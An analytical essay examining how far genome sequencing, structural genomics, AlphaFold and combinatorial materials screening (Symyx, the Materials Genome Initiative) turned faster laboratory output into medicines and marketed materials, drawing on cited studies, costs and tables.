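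Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, counted all six of his forecasts for 2010 as true, "with some caveats". But he also wrote that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast about primary-care doctors. A decade later, experts interviewed by the trade magazine GEN said that doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic results. The United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. Some surgeons had removed both breasts from patients whose gene variants had no known significance.

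Collins was also too optimistic about gene therapy, which he expected to work for a few conditions by 2010. The FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. But he was far too cautious about the price of sequencing. He expected a genome to cost less than $1,000 by 2030, and Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. In 2000 he suggested that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" would come in 15 or 20 years. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* argues that no such transformation occurred, and the later date, 2020, has now passed too.

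### Why the data did not quickly become treatments

Some of the delay came from developing drugs after a gene was found. Collins's laboratory and several others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989 after years of work, at an estimated cost of $50 million. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could do it in a few days. But the first drug to act on the faulty protein, ivacaftor, was not approved until 2012, after researchers had screened about 228,000 compounds on cells and chemists had improved one that showed an effect. It suited only about 4% of patients. A combination that could help about 90% of them followed in 2019, after 30 years of work that finding the gene faster would not have avoided.

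Cystic fibrosis was also an easy case, because damage to one gene causes it. In common diseases, many variants each change the risk slightly. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) counted 217 genes associated with type 2 diabetes before two recent studies and 862 after them.

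Researchers find these variants with genome-wide association studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. Most of these studies use chips to test about a million common variants instead of sequencing whole genomes, although designing the chips required the reference genome and a catalogue of human variation. With a million tests, the usual 5% threshold for significance would produce 50,000 false positives, so researchers accept an association only if its *p*-value is below 5 × 10^(−8).

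Suppose a variant sits on 33% of the chromosomes of people with diabetes and 30% of those of people without it. The odds that a given chromosome carries the variant are then about 1.15 times as high in people with diabetes. With 2,000 people in each group, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors and fails the test. With 10,000, it is about 6.5 standard errors and passes easily. If the difference were one percentage point, researchers would need about 63,000 people in each group for an even chance of detecting it. Larger studies therefore find more variants, but most of the additional ones have smaller effects.

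A polygenic score adds these small effects together for one person:

*S* = Σ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of copies of variant *i* that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *β*ᵢ is its estimated effect, usually the logarithm of the odds ratio. The scores can identify people at high risk, but most patients come from the rest of the population. If 8% of people have three times the risk of everyone else, they account for only about 21% of cases. Most people in the original studies were of European descent, and the scores work less well in people of other ancestries. A score may help doctors decide who should take an existing treatment, but it does not provide a new one.

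To make a new drug, researchers need to know which gene a variant affects and how. Most variants linked to common diseases lie outside the roughly 1.5% of the genome that codes for proteins. Neighbouring variants also tend to be inherited together, so a study usually identifies a stretch of DNA containing many variants that could be responsible. For example, some of the variants linked most strongly to obesity lie inside the gene FTO, but later experiments suggested that they act partly by changing the activity of another gene, IRX3, about half a million bases away.

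Once researchers have the right gene, they must work out whether a drug should block its protein or boost it, and whether any drug can, before the development steps described earlier. Minikel and colleagues cite estimates that programmes prompted by genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the genetic finding to the first trial, and 21 years from the finding to approval. On that schedule, a discovery from 2007, when large association studies began, would lead to an approved drug in 2028. Collins's forecast of gene-based drugs for common diseases by 2020 was therefore too early, even if every target had been sound.

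### Does genetic evidence pick better drug targets?

A drug can have a large effect even when common variants near the gene for its target have small ones. Statins lower cholesterol a great deal, although common variants near the gene for the protein they block change it only slightly. A drug can nearly shut a protein down, while a variant may alter its activity by a few per cent.

Minikel and colleagues tested how well genetic evidence separates successful drugs from failures. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000. They compared these with 81,939 links between genes and traits, and counted a pair as having genetic support if the target's gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one. Only 7.3% of the pairs had it. They then calculated

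relative success = (*X*₁/*N*₁) / (*X*₀/*N*₀)

where *N*₁ is the number of supported pairs that entered human trials and *X*₁ the number of those that led to an approved drug, while *N*₀ and *X*₀ are the same counts for pairs without support. The answer was 2.6. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, and above 2 for association studies. Most of the advantage appeared in phases II and III, when trials test whether a drug works. This is what one would expect if genetics has greater predictive validity than many laboratory tests.

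The study looked back at drugs whose outcomes were already known, few of which companies had chosen because of genetics. Of 38 approved pairs that had support from association studies and a known launch year, 18 gained that support only in the launch year or later. The timing doesn't make the link between gene and disease any less real, but researchers may be more likely to name a gene as the cause if a successful drug already acts on it. If so, the 2.6 figure could be too high for programmes that start from genetics alone.

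The ratio also applies only to targets that had already reached trials, so it does not mean that a gene picked from an association study is likely to yield a drug. Of 19 genes in which single mutations cause forms of diabetes, four were targets of approved diabetes drugs. Association studies had identified 217 diabetes genes before 2020, and only one that lacked single-gene evidence was the target of an approved drug. Of the 645 genes they added later, two were targets.

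Companies had barely begun to act on this evidence. In the 2022 data, only 4.8% of pairs in active trials had genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2% of abandoned pairs. If the ratio of 2.6 holds, raising the supported share from 4.8% to half would lift an overall success rate of 10% to about 17%. That would be a large improvement, but it would offset only about seven years of decline in drugs per dollar at the pre-2010 rate.

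### Where patients have benefited

Sequencing has helped patients soonest where the sequence is enough to make a diagnosis. Many children with rare disorders have one damaging variant, and finding it gives doctors the diagnosis. In a pilot for Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, doctors sequenced 4,660 people from 2,183 families, many of whom had gone years without an explanation, and diagnosed about 25% of the patients. About a quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected care. Some families could start a treatment or stop a useless one, but most rare diseases still have no approved drug.

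Prenatal testing relies on counting large numbers of DNA fragments. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments from the placenta. A fetus with Down syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so if placental fragments make up 10% of the total, the share from that chromosome rises by only 5%. Counting 10,000 fragments from chromosome 21 reduces random variation to about 1%, which makes the increase detectable. In a trial of 15,841 women published in 2015, such a test detected all 38 cases of Down syndrome, while standard screening detected 30. The blood test gave nine false alarms, compared with 854 for standard screening. With the blood test, far fewer women would need an invasive test that carries a small risk of miscarriage.

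Laboratories also use sequencing to design vaccines and track infections. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within days Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose in March. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, so trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Laboratories later shared more than 15 million coronavirus genomes, which helped them recognise new variants such as Omicron within weeks of appearing.

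Doctors routinely test some lung, breast and bowel tumours for particular mutations before choosing a drug. Haslam, Kim and Prasad estimated in 2021 that about 14% of American cancer patients were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genetics and about 7% would respond to one. Some of the best-known of these drugs depended little on cheap sequencing. Collins lists trastuzumab and imatinib among the successes of targeted treatment, but researchers had identified the targets of both by the 1980s.

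The PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower cholesterol, are a clearer case of drugs that came from human genetics. In 2003 researchers found that overactive versions of the PCSK9 gene caused very high cholesterol in some French families. Others then found people with broken copies of the gene, who had low cholesterol and far fewer heart attacks but seemed otherwise healthy. Their health suggested that a drug could safely block the protein, and the FDA approved two in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients already taking statins, one of these drugs cut the share who had a heart attack, stroke or similar event from 11.3% to 9.8% over about two years. The researchers only needed to sequence one gene in well-chosen people, so whole genomes at $60 each would have saved them little.

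Association studies contributed to Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin distorts red blood cells. In 2007 and 2008, such studies linked variants in a gene called BCL11A to high levels of fetal haemoglobin. The body normally stops making this form after birth, but it can replace the faulty one. Laboratory work showed that BCL11A switches off fetal haemoglobin production. Casgevy uses CRISPR to disable the stretch of DNA that keeps BCL11A active in blood-forming cells. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis, and British and American regulators approved the treatment in late 2023. Patients need high-dose chemotherapy first, and the American list price is $2.2 million, so the treatment has reached only a small share of those who could benefit.

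In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported a gene-editing treatment made for one baby, KJ Muldoon. He had a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of affected infants. Sequencing identified his mutations within days of birth. A team then designed an editor to correct one of them, tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and gave him the first dose when he was about six months old. He could soon eat more protein and take half as much ammonia-lowering medicine. The doctors could not safely take a sample of his liver, so they do not know how many cells the treatment corrected. They must follow him for years to learn how long the benefit lasts. The team could move so quickly because it already knew which gene to repair and how to get an editor into the liver. For most common diseases, researchers know neither.

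## What did mass production of protein structures deliver?

Researchers may know which gene matters in a disease without knowing the three-dimensional shape of its protein, which a drug has to fit. The gene's sequence gives the order of the protein's amino acids but doesn't directly show how the chain folds. Genome projects were identifying new proteins far faster than laboratories could work out their structures, so around 2000 several governments began funding structural genomics, the mass production of protein structures. The American programme, the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), ran from 2000 to 2015 under the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS).

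Drug companies had reason to be interested in the new programmes, which promised to revive the design of drugs to fit known protein structures by supplying structures for many new targets. According to BioCentury's *Structural genomics*, determining a structure then took two years or more and cost over $100,000, and high-throughput screening had become more fashionable than structure-based design.

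### From gene to model

PSI centres solved nearly 90% of their structures by X-ray crystallography. Researchers put a copy of the protein's gene into bacteria or other cells, which make the protein. They usually give the protein a short tag that sticks to metal in a column, so they can wash everything else away. They mix drops of the pure protein with hundreds of different solutions and wait days or weeks to see whether crystals grow. A single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to measure, but in a crystal vast numbers of copies line up and reinforce each other's signal. Researchers put the crystal in an X-ray beam, usually at a ring-shaped particle accelerator called a synchrotron, and record a pattern of spots.

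A computer combines the spots into a map of the electrons in the crystal:

*ρ*(**x**) = (1/*V*) Σ |*F*ₕ| cos(2π**h**·**x** − *φ*ₕ)

Here *ρ*(**x**) is the density of electrons at position **x** in the crystal's repeating unit, and *V* is the volume of that unit. Each spot, labelled **h**, contributes a wave with height |*F*ₕ| and phase *φ*ₕ, and the phase sets where the wave's peaks fall. Researchers calculate the height from the spot's brightness, but the detector cannot record the phase. If a similar protein has a known structure, they can use it to estimate the phases. For a new shape, they often make the protein with selenium atoms in it and compare the patterns at several X-ray wavelengths. They then fit the chain of amino acids into the map.

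PSI centres automated nearly every step in determining the structures of proteins that were easy to work with, according to NIGMS's 2007 *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, written by outside scientists. Robots copied genes, purified proteins and tested crystallisation conditions. At synchrotrons, other robots mounted and centred the crystals, and software turned the data into models.

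Most proteins still failed at some stage of the process. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* gives a count from a government-funded centre in Seattle that used similar methods on proteins from pathogens.

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene copied | 4,178 | |
| Soluble protein made | 2,376 | 57% |
| Protein purified | 1,483 | 62% |
| Usable crystals grown | 726 | 49% |
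| X-ray structure solved | 226 | 31% |

Only 5.4% of the proteins got through every stage, though work on some was continuing. Even if every purified protein had crystallised, the overall rate would have doubled to about 11%, assuming the last stage's success rate stayed the same. *fDETECT webserver* puts typical success rates at 2 to 10% and says that failed attempts account for more than 60% of the cost of determining structures.

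Robots let a centre start work on more proteins, but they could not make a poorly soluble protein dissolve. A centre could meet its targets by replacing a failed protein with another, so the method favoured proteins that were easy to work with. A biologist who needed a particular structure might instead spend years adjusting the protein and the experimental conditions.

### One structure for each family

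PSI's founders proposed sorting proteins into families by sequence and solving the structures of representative members of each, rather than of every protein, as NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting* describes. Evolution changes a protein's sequence faster than its shape, so a computer can often model a protein from the known structure of a relative, a method called homology modelling.

Norvell, who headed the PSI, described it in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* as a ten-year, $600 million effort. The 2007 panel put the actual and planned budget for the first two phases, which ran to 2010, at $765 million. In *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, Michalska and Joachimiak (2021) count more than 1,100 structures from the first phase, over 4,800 by the end of the second and over 9,400 by the end of the programme.

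In *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006), Chandonia and Brenner made the main independent count of what the early funding produced, although both worked with one of the PSI centres. The first four rows below come from that paper, the fifth from The Scientist's meeting report *Structural bio meeting folds*, and the last from the 2007 panel.

| Laboratories and period | Average cost per structure |
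|---|---|
| Traditional American laboratories, 2003 estimate | $250,000–300,000 |
| All PSI centres, September 2000 to January 2005 | $211,000 |
| All PSI centres, last year of that period | $138,000 |
| Most productive PSI centre, same year | $67,000 |
| Four best PSI centres, 2005 | $87,000 |
| PSI, 2007 | nearly $100,000 |

The cost per structure fell two- to fourfold, far less than the cost of sequencing a genome did. One piece of DNA behaves much like another, so a single chemical process can read them all, whereas each protein needs its own conditions to dissolve and crystallise. PSI's structures were also smaller on average than traditional ones. After adjusting for size, Chandonia and Brenner found that the centres' costs in the latest year were 66 to 85% of the traditional figure. That figure was an estimate whose method nobody had published.

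In 2000 Brenner and Michael Levitt had predicted that careful selection could raise the share of structures with a new fold, or a new superfamily (a group of distantly related families), to about 40%. By 2004 PSI's share was 16%, four times that of traditional laboratories. Some centres were still solving proteins similar to ones with known structures, sometimes because another laboratory had finished first and sometimes because the centre had chosen several related proteins for medical reasons. PSI did much better by a looser standard. Michalska and Joachimiak report that 85% of the structures from its first two phases shared less than 30% of their sequence with any protein already solved.

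In the latest year covered by the 2006 study, structural genomics centres worldwide produced about a fifth of new structures, but about half of the first structures for a protein family. Some of this work replaced that of traditional laboratories, which solved fewer first structures as the centres solved more. The total had therefore stayed at around 20 first structures a month since 1999. A different measure, based on comparing sequences directly, showed the total still rising.

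A good traditional laboratory could match the centres on cost. Tom Steitz's group, with about $1.5 million a year, solved the structure of the larger half of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells. That structure revealed six proteins with new folds. The group's structures cost about $166,000 each, but they contained many different protein chains, so the cost per chain was only $14,000, less than a quarter of the best PSI centre's.

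### Were the structures useful to biologists?

Chandonia and Brenner also compared 104 structures from structural genomics centres with 104 from other laboratories, all deposited in the same year. The centres' structures had a median of 4 citations, compared with 11.5 for the others. A third of the centres' structures had no published paper, so the gap partly reflects how little the centres had written about their results.

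The 2007 panel praised PSI's automation but rejected its purpose. It wrote that most of the structures were "divorced from biological function", because the centres chose proteins for their novelty and rarely studied what those proteins did. Proteins usually work by changing shape or by binding to other proteins or smaller molecules, and a structure of one isolated piece may show none of this. The panel also found little benefit for drug development. The details of a drug's binding site start to differ once two proteins share less than about 80% of their sequence, so chemists need the structure of the target itself or a very close relative.

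The panel also thought PSI could never finish. A recent analysis had sorted ten million protein sequences into about 300,000 clusters, of which about 10,000 had a known structure. PSI had supplied the structures for about 15% of those, or 0.5% of all the clusters, and sequencing kept adding clusters. Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most new clusters had only one or a few members, so solving the large families first could still cover most proteins. He also said that about 35% of PSI's structures had a function established by experiment, and another 45% had one assigned by computer.

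Later figures support Berg on coverage. *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* (2014) attributes about half of the growth in coverage to structural genomics, which produced about a tenth of new structures. It estimates that reaching 55% coverage would take 15 more years with such programmes and about twice as long without them. But more coverage does not answer the complaint that biologists had little use for the structures.

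In 2010 NIGMS told the centres to work with biologists on proteins the biologists considered important, and in 2013 it announced that it would close the programme. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reports that government-wide cuts had reduced the budget of the National Institutes of Health, NIGMS's parent agency, by 5%, and that the agency was rejecting more than 80% of grant applications. NIGMS's advisers had concluded that PSI had succeeded but had run its course. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer and longtime critic, argued that a few hundred individual researchers given the same money would have chosen more relevant proteins. Steven Almo, who led a PSI centre, said the closure came just as the new approach was becoming productive.

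PSI's techniques came into wider use than its structures did. By 2007 about 75% of users at Stanford's synchrotron were collecting data remotely from their own laboratories. Michalska and Joachimiak note that researchers solved about 20 structures from the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007, but over 1,200 from the Covid-19 virus by early 2021. Automation explains only part of the increase, since the pandemic also brought far more money and people, and electron microscopes had improved greatly.

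### Programmes with other goals

The Structural Genomics Consortium, a partnership of universities and drug companies founded in 2003, chose its proteins for their medical relevance. *High-throughput production of human proteins for crystallization* describes a list of 1,269 human proteins and a policy of publishing methods and sharing the engineered genes. The consortium's early structures cost about $125,000 each, according to The Scientist's *Big numbers, new tools at Keystone*. By 2013 it had produced 1,195 structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and compound tools, as *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* reports. A chemical probe is a compound that acts selectively on one protein, so biologists can use it to find out what the protein does. Structures, antibodies and probes are intermediate outputs, and the totals do not show how many medicines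 depended on them.

Japan's Protein 3000 project set out to solve 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), some of whom took part in the project, say in *The evolution of structural genomics* that it was the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and that critics attacked how it distributed the money. They credit it with 1,192 unique families and PSI with 597, but the PSI figure covers only the years to January 2005.

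Their best example of an unexpected benefit involves a human protein then called Zc3h12a. Mice without it developed severe immune disease, but nobody knew how the protein worked. Standley found that it weakly resembled a protein of unknown function whose structure had been solved by a structural genomics project. Both had a cluster of the same amino acids, arranged as in enzymes that cut RNA. Experiments confirmed that the human protein cuts RNA, and researchers later found that suppressing it in immune cells helped the cells attack tumours. A biologist choosing proteins for their known importance would probably have ignored the protein of unknown function. This is a single success chosen by participants, so it doesn't show how often such benefits occurred.

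### Does AlphaFold vindicate the programmes?

AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and those of related proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Standley and colleagues argue that AlphaFold depended on the range of structures that structural genomics set out to provide, and that critics therefore judged Protein 3000 too hastily.

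Structural genomics programmes determined over 14,000 structures worldwide. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* gives 177,806 files in the archive in 2020, so the programmes supplied about 8% of the total. AlphaFold's training set differed from the 2020 archive, and a new shape probably improves such a program more than another copy of a familiar one. The programmes' share of the useful variety was therefore probably above 8%. Measuring their contribution would require retraining AlphaFold without their structures, and nobody seems to have published such a test. The loss in accuracy might be small, because traditional laboratories supplied most of the archive and would have solved some of the missing families.

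AlphaFold also benefited from a decades-old archive that stored structures in a common format anyone could use, which did not require high throughput. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, called public data "essential" to its development, according to BioRN. Structural genomics centres strengthened public data sharing by releasing structures promptly and helping to set standards, but a rule requiring all scientists to share their data would help even if each laboratory worked slowly.

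Researchers also had a fair way to compare prediction methods, a contest called CASP. Every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet released, so nobody can adjust a method to fit the answers. PSI's speed helped here because organisers could count on its centres to solve particular proteins within the contest's four-month schedule. Berg said PSI had supplied most of the structures for the latest round. But the contest needs far fewer structures than PSI produced.

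The 2007 panel saw "no compelling evidence" that more new structures would greatly improve homology modelling, and PSI's first 2,700 had not done so. AlphaFold later succeeded with a different method, which needed huge numbers of sequences and advances in machine learning as well as known structures. Its success weakens the claim that PSI's structures were of little use, but it does not show that PSI spent its money well. Petsko's few hundred researchers would also have added structures to the public archive, though probably from fewer new families.

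### What has prediction changed in drug discovery?

By 2026 a researcher could look up a predicted structure for almost any human protein. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, published that year, reports that AlphaFold raised the share of amino acids in human proteins with a known or predicted structure from 48% to 76%. The number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29. The gain was smaller for proteins linked to disease, many of whose structures researchers had already solved.

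Lack of a protein structure had not held back most successful drugs. RCSB PDB's *Impact of PDB Structures on US FDA Drug Approvals 2010-2016* links 5,913 archived structures to 184 of the 210 new drugs approved in those years, or about 32 structures for each. The archive's own staff made this count, and a link does not prove that a structure helped. The count also leaves out projects that companies abandoned because they lacked a structure. But it illustrates how chemists work. They solve the structure of the same target repeatedly, with different compounds attached, to see how each one fits. PSI's measure of novelty would count nearly all of those structures as repeats.

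AlphaFold can provide a first model in minutes, which helps most when nobody has solved the target's structure. It may save the two years that a structure once took, but that is a small part of a drug project. Its predictions can also be wrong about the interactions that matter in a drug. When Standley and colleagues tested a 2022 version on 25 pairs of antibodies and the molecules they bind, it predicted three correctly. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind small molecules, but chemists still have to make the compounds and test them. An accurate model of a protein also doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

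## Did faster materials screening bring new materials to market?

A new plastic or alloy doesn't have to work in a patient, so companies can usually sell it without years of clinical trials. If trials were the main reason that faster laboratory work produced few extra medicines, materials research should have gained more from the same methods than drug research did. But new materials are also slow to reach the market, because a manufacturer has to learn to make tonnes of the substance, check that it lasts, and persuade customers to build it into their products.

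### Many compositions on one plate

The idea is older than the screening robots of the drug industry. Hanak (1970), in *The “multiple-sample concept” in materials research*, questioned the habit of making and studying one composition at a time. He used sputtering, in which charged gas atoms strike a solid target and knock its atoms loose, so that they settle on a nearby plate as a thin film. If two targets of different elements sit side by side, each part of the plate collects more of the element it is closer to. The share of element A at position *x* is

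*a*(*x*) / (*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*))

where *a* and *b* are the rates at which atoms of the two elements arrive. If *a* falls from 9 units to 1 across the plate while *b* rises from 1 to 9, a single film contains every mixture from 90% A to 10% A. Hanak worked out the composition at each point from the thickness of the film, which saved him from analysing every spot chemically.

He was looking for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. He reported finding new two-element superconductors thirty times as fast as before and predicted a gain of several hundredfold for mixtures of more elements. Varying the proportions in steps of 1% gives 101 compositions for two elements, 5,151 for three and 176,851 for four. At one sample a day, the three-element set would take 14 years. A single film deposited from three targets arranged in a triangle can cover much of that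 set.

Researchers can use a gradient to explore a few elements thoroughly. To explore more elements, a Berkeley team led by the physicist Xiao-Dong Xiang and the chemist Peter Schultz used stencils, as *A combinatorial approach to materials discovery* (1995) describes. Scientific American's *Cracking the Combination* explains that the team sprayed seven metal oxides, one at a time, onto a grid of 128 rectangles, each one millimetre by two. For each oxide they added a different stencil that shielded some rows or columns. The layers were 1 to 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick, according to Berkeley Lab, and the researchers then baked the plate to mix them.

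If each stencil covers a different half of the grid, every extra layer doubles the number of combinations, so *n* layers give up to 2^*n*, or 128 for seven layers. Split-and-mix synthesis in drug research also makes many products from a few operations, but with stencils researchers can tell what went into a sample from its position.

The researchers then measured the samples' electrical resistance at different temperatures. They had designed several to reproduce two known superconductors, and these lost their resistance at 80 to 90 degrees above absolute zero. The first library therefore showed that the method could recover known materials. Expectations were much higher. Wooldridge wrote in *Tiny Metal Libraries A Big Tool For Materials Scientists* that the Berkeley scientists had raised the pace from about one compound a day to as many as 10,000. Xiang more cautiously told Discover (1996)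 that the technique would speed up trial and error without changing how scientists guide the search.

### What a thin film can and cannot reveal

Testing soon became the bottleneck. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer, said in MIT Technology Review's *Winning Combinations* (1998) that making 100,000 compounds at once is of little use if researchers still have to test them one by one. Researchers could screen quickly only for the few properties that had quick tests. To find phosphors, which glow when light or electrons strike them, they could shine ultraviolet light on a whole plate and look for the brightest spots. To find active catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions, they could use an infrared sensor to detect the heat the reactions gave off. But nobody had a way to measure the strength of a billionth of a gram of material.

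Even an accurate test may mislead if the product will not be a thin film. Atoms spread through a solid in a time of roughly

*t* ≈ *L*² / *D*

where *L* is the distance they have to travel and *D* measures how fast they move at a given temperature. In a stack of layers 10 nanometres thick they have a thousandth as far to go as in a powder with grains of 10 micrometres, so they mix about a million times faster. A film that needs one second in the furnace corresponds to a powder that needs nearly twelve days. The film may therefore form a compound that the powder doesn't form in any practical time. The plate underneath can also stretch or squeeze a film, and atoms that land on a cool surface may freeze in place before they reach their most stable arrangement. Encyclopedia.pub, discussing alloys of manganese and aluminium, notes that thin films can contain phases (distinct crystal structures)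 that the bulk alloy lacks, and that familiar phases can appear over a different range of compositions.

The strength of a load-bearing metal depends not only on its composition but also on the size of its crystal grains and on tiny flaws, both of which depend on how a factory casts, rolls and heats it. A small sputtered film has not been through these steps. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a test on a film therefore has low predictive validity for a steel beam, but much higher validity for a product that is itself a film. Xiang's group worked on a product of the second kind when it built several thousand tiny capacitors, devices that store charge in memory chips, each with a slightly different ceramic layer. The best layer, which contained barium, strontium, titanium and a little tungsten, leaked less charge than any known before, but MIT Technology Review reported that chipmakers would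 not adopt it soon, because it still had to fit their manufacturing process.

### Symyx: the commercial test

Schultz and the entrepreneur Alejandro Zaffaroni founded Symyx Technologies in 1994 to apply the Berkeley method commercially. According to *Symyx Technologies, Inc*, the company was the first to try this in materials research and claimed to work 100 times faster than traditional laboratories.

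Symyx Technologies told investors in its annual report for 2008 (*Form 10-K*) that its tools let customers run 10 to 25 times more experiments a year at 90% lower cost each. A chemist and a technician who used to manage 500 to 1,000 experiments a year could thus do 5,000 to 25,000. That is a large gain, though far below the 10,000-fold figure of 1996. At those rates, a customer's laboratory bill would have stayed the same with ten times as many experiments and risen to two and a half times as much with 25 times as many, so the extra experiments had to pay for themselves by finding better materials.

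Large companies expected faster screening to bring new materials to market. The German chemical maker Hoechst signed a five-year, $43 million contract in 1997. ExxonMobil followed in 2003 with a five-year deal worth about $200 million, and Dow Chemical agreed to pay about $120 million over five years from 2005. BioWorld (2003) reports that ExxonMobil and Symyx justified their deal by pointing to drug companies, which they said had used high-throughput methods to cut research cycles by 50 to 90% and raise the chance of success in the discovery phase from 20% to more than 50%. They hoped to do the same for fuels, lubricants and chemicals. Even if those figures were accurate, they described intermediate results, and the number of new drugs per research dollar was still falling in 2003.

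Some of the discoveries reached customers. By about 2005, companies were using three materials from Symyx: a catalyst at Dow, a phosphor at the imaging company Agfa-Gevaert, and a polymer for electronics at the Japanese company JSR. Berkeley Lab, which owned the original patents, also lists a polymer coating for the plates on which biologists study many proteins at once, and two Dow products made using jointly discovered catalysts. The total is about five commercial uses. By the end of 2009, Symyx held more than 350 patents.

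The Dow catalysts are the best case for the method. Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *Dow and Symyx Technologies Commence Alliance Agreement* reports that Dow used them to make Versify, a family of flexible plastics launched in early 2004, after about five years of joint research. That is quick for a new material. Dow valued the results enough to guarantee minimum royalties from 2008 to 2015. Catalysts suit high-throughput work unusually well, because they are very hard to design from theory and chemists can test them doing their actual job in a small vessel. They also don't have to last for decades, as materials in a bridge or an aircraft do.

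ExxonMobil and Dow nevertheless cut back. The table gives the revenue that Symyx reported from each of them, in millions of dollars.

| Year | ExxonMobil | Dow | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 51.3 | 29.3 | 80.6 |
| 2007 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 71.8 |
| 2008 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 53.2 |
| 2009 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 39.3 |

Symyx's main agreement with ExxonMobil expired in May 2008, and its alliance with Dow expired at the end of 2009. Symyx had already bought a scientific software company for $123 million in 2007, and by 2008 software brought in most of its revenue. In February 2010 it agreed to transfer its laboratory business to a new firm led by that unit's former president. According to Symyx Technologies' *Form 10-K* for 2009, Symyx would give the new firm the equipment, some patents and about $8.6 million, mostly in cash, in return for a $10 million note and a stake of about 19.5%. The rest of Symyx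 merged the same year with Accelrys, another software company, in a deal that Xconomy's *After Assimilating Symyx, San Diego’s Accelrys Sets Ambitious Course for Scientific Software* values at about $175 million. A 2007 profile by AUTM, an association for people who license university inventions, had valued Symyx at about $750 million.

The sale doesn't prove that the method failed, because a technique that every large competitor uses may be valuable to all of them and still earn its inventor very little. As early as 2003, Hewes, Kaiser and colleagues wrote in a chemical encyclopaedia that such methods had become "relatively ubiquitous" in companies working on advanced materials, catalysts and polymers. Symyx's customers had learned to do the work themselves, and Symyx named their laboratories as its main competitor for research contracts. The recession of 2008 also led customers to delay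 or cancel orders.

Those companies rarely reveal how they found a product, so high-throughput screening certainly produced more than five of these materials. But Symyx's contracts also entitled it to milestone payments when its discoveries passed agreed stages, and in early 2010, after fifteen years, it described their total as "immaterial". If its screens had regularly produced materials that passed those stages, the total should have been larger.

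### The Materials Genome Initiative

The American government made a broader attempt in June 2011, when President Obama announced the Materials Genome Initiative. Its founding paper, *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness*, said that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. The initiative aimed to deploy materials at least twice as fast, at a fraction of the cost, by combining computer models, experiments and shared data. Obama asked for $100 million to start the programme, and by 2016 the White House put federal spending on it at more than $500 million.

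The founding paper divides the path to market into seven stages: discovery, development, optimisation, design of the product around the material, certification, manufacturing and deployment. High-throughput methods help mainly with the first three. If discovery takes 3 years out of 15, even instant discovery would leave 12 years, so the whole process could become at most 1.25 times faster (Amdahl's law). To halve the total time, the programme also had to shorten certification and manufacturing. It relied on models that predict how a material will behave in a factory and in service to do this.

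No published study seems to have compared times to market before and after 2011. The nearest thing is a 2018 forecast by the research institute RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. RTI asked industry specialists what they would expect from much better shared data, models and tools. Their answers implied that new materials would reach the market about 35% sooner, or roughly one and a half times as fast, which is short of the official aim. RTI estimated that this infrastructure, which did not yet exist, would bring benefits worth $123 billion to $270 billion a year.

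The government's 2021 strategic plan kept the original ambition, but an agency could meet the plan's three goals without any material reaching the market sooner. The goals were to connect the country's research tools and databases, make better use of materials data, and train people.

A fair measurement would be difficult even now. In 2026, the average development time for materials that researchers began working on after 2011 and that are already on sale could not exceed 15 years, because slower projects would not have finished. It would look like progress even if development were no faster. Researchers would need to follow every project from its start, including those that companies abandoned, and compare them with projects from an earlier decade.

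### Steels designed by computer

Supporters of the initiative often cite QuesTek, an Illinois company that designs alloys by computer. Its first big success was Ferrium S53, a corrosion-resistant steel for aircraft landing gear, which lets the US Air Force avoid the toxic cadmium coating that older steels need. Work began around 1999, and the steel first flew at the end of 2010. A second steel, Ferrium M54, took from 2007 to 2014 to reach the US Navy's T-45 training jet, where it forms part of the hook that catches a cable when the plane lands on a ship.

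QuesTek's engineers developed both steels without screening a large library. They started from the properties they wanted and worked backwards to the internal structure that would provide them. They then used thermodynamic databases to calculate which crystals would form at each temperature for a given recipe. This let them reject most recipes on a computer and cast only a few test batches, using what they learned from each to design the next. The databases relied on decades of careful measurements, many made one sample at a time.

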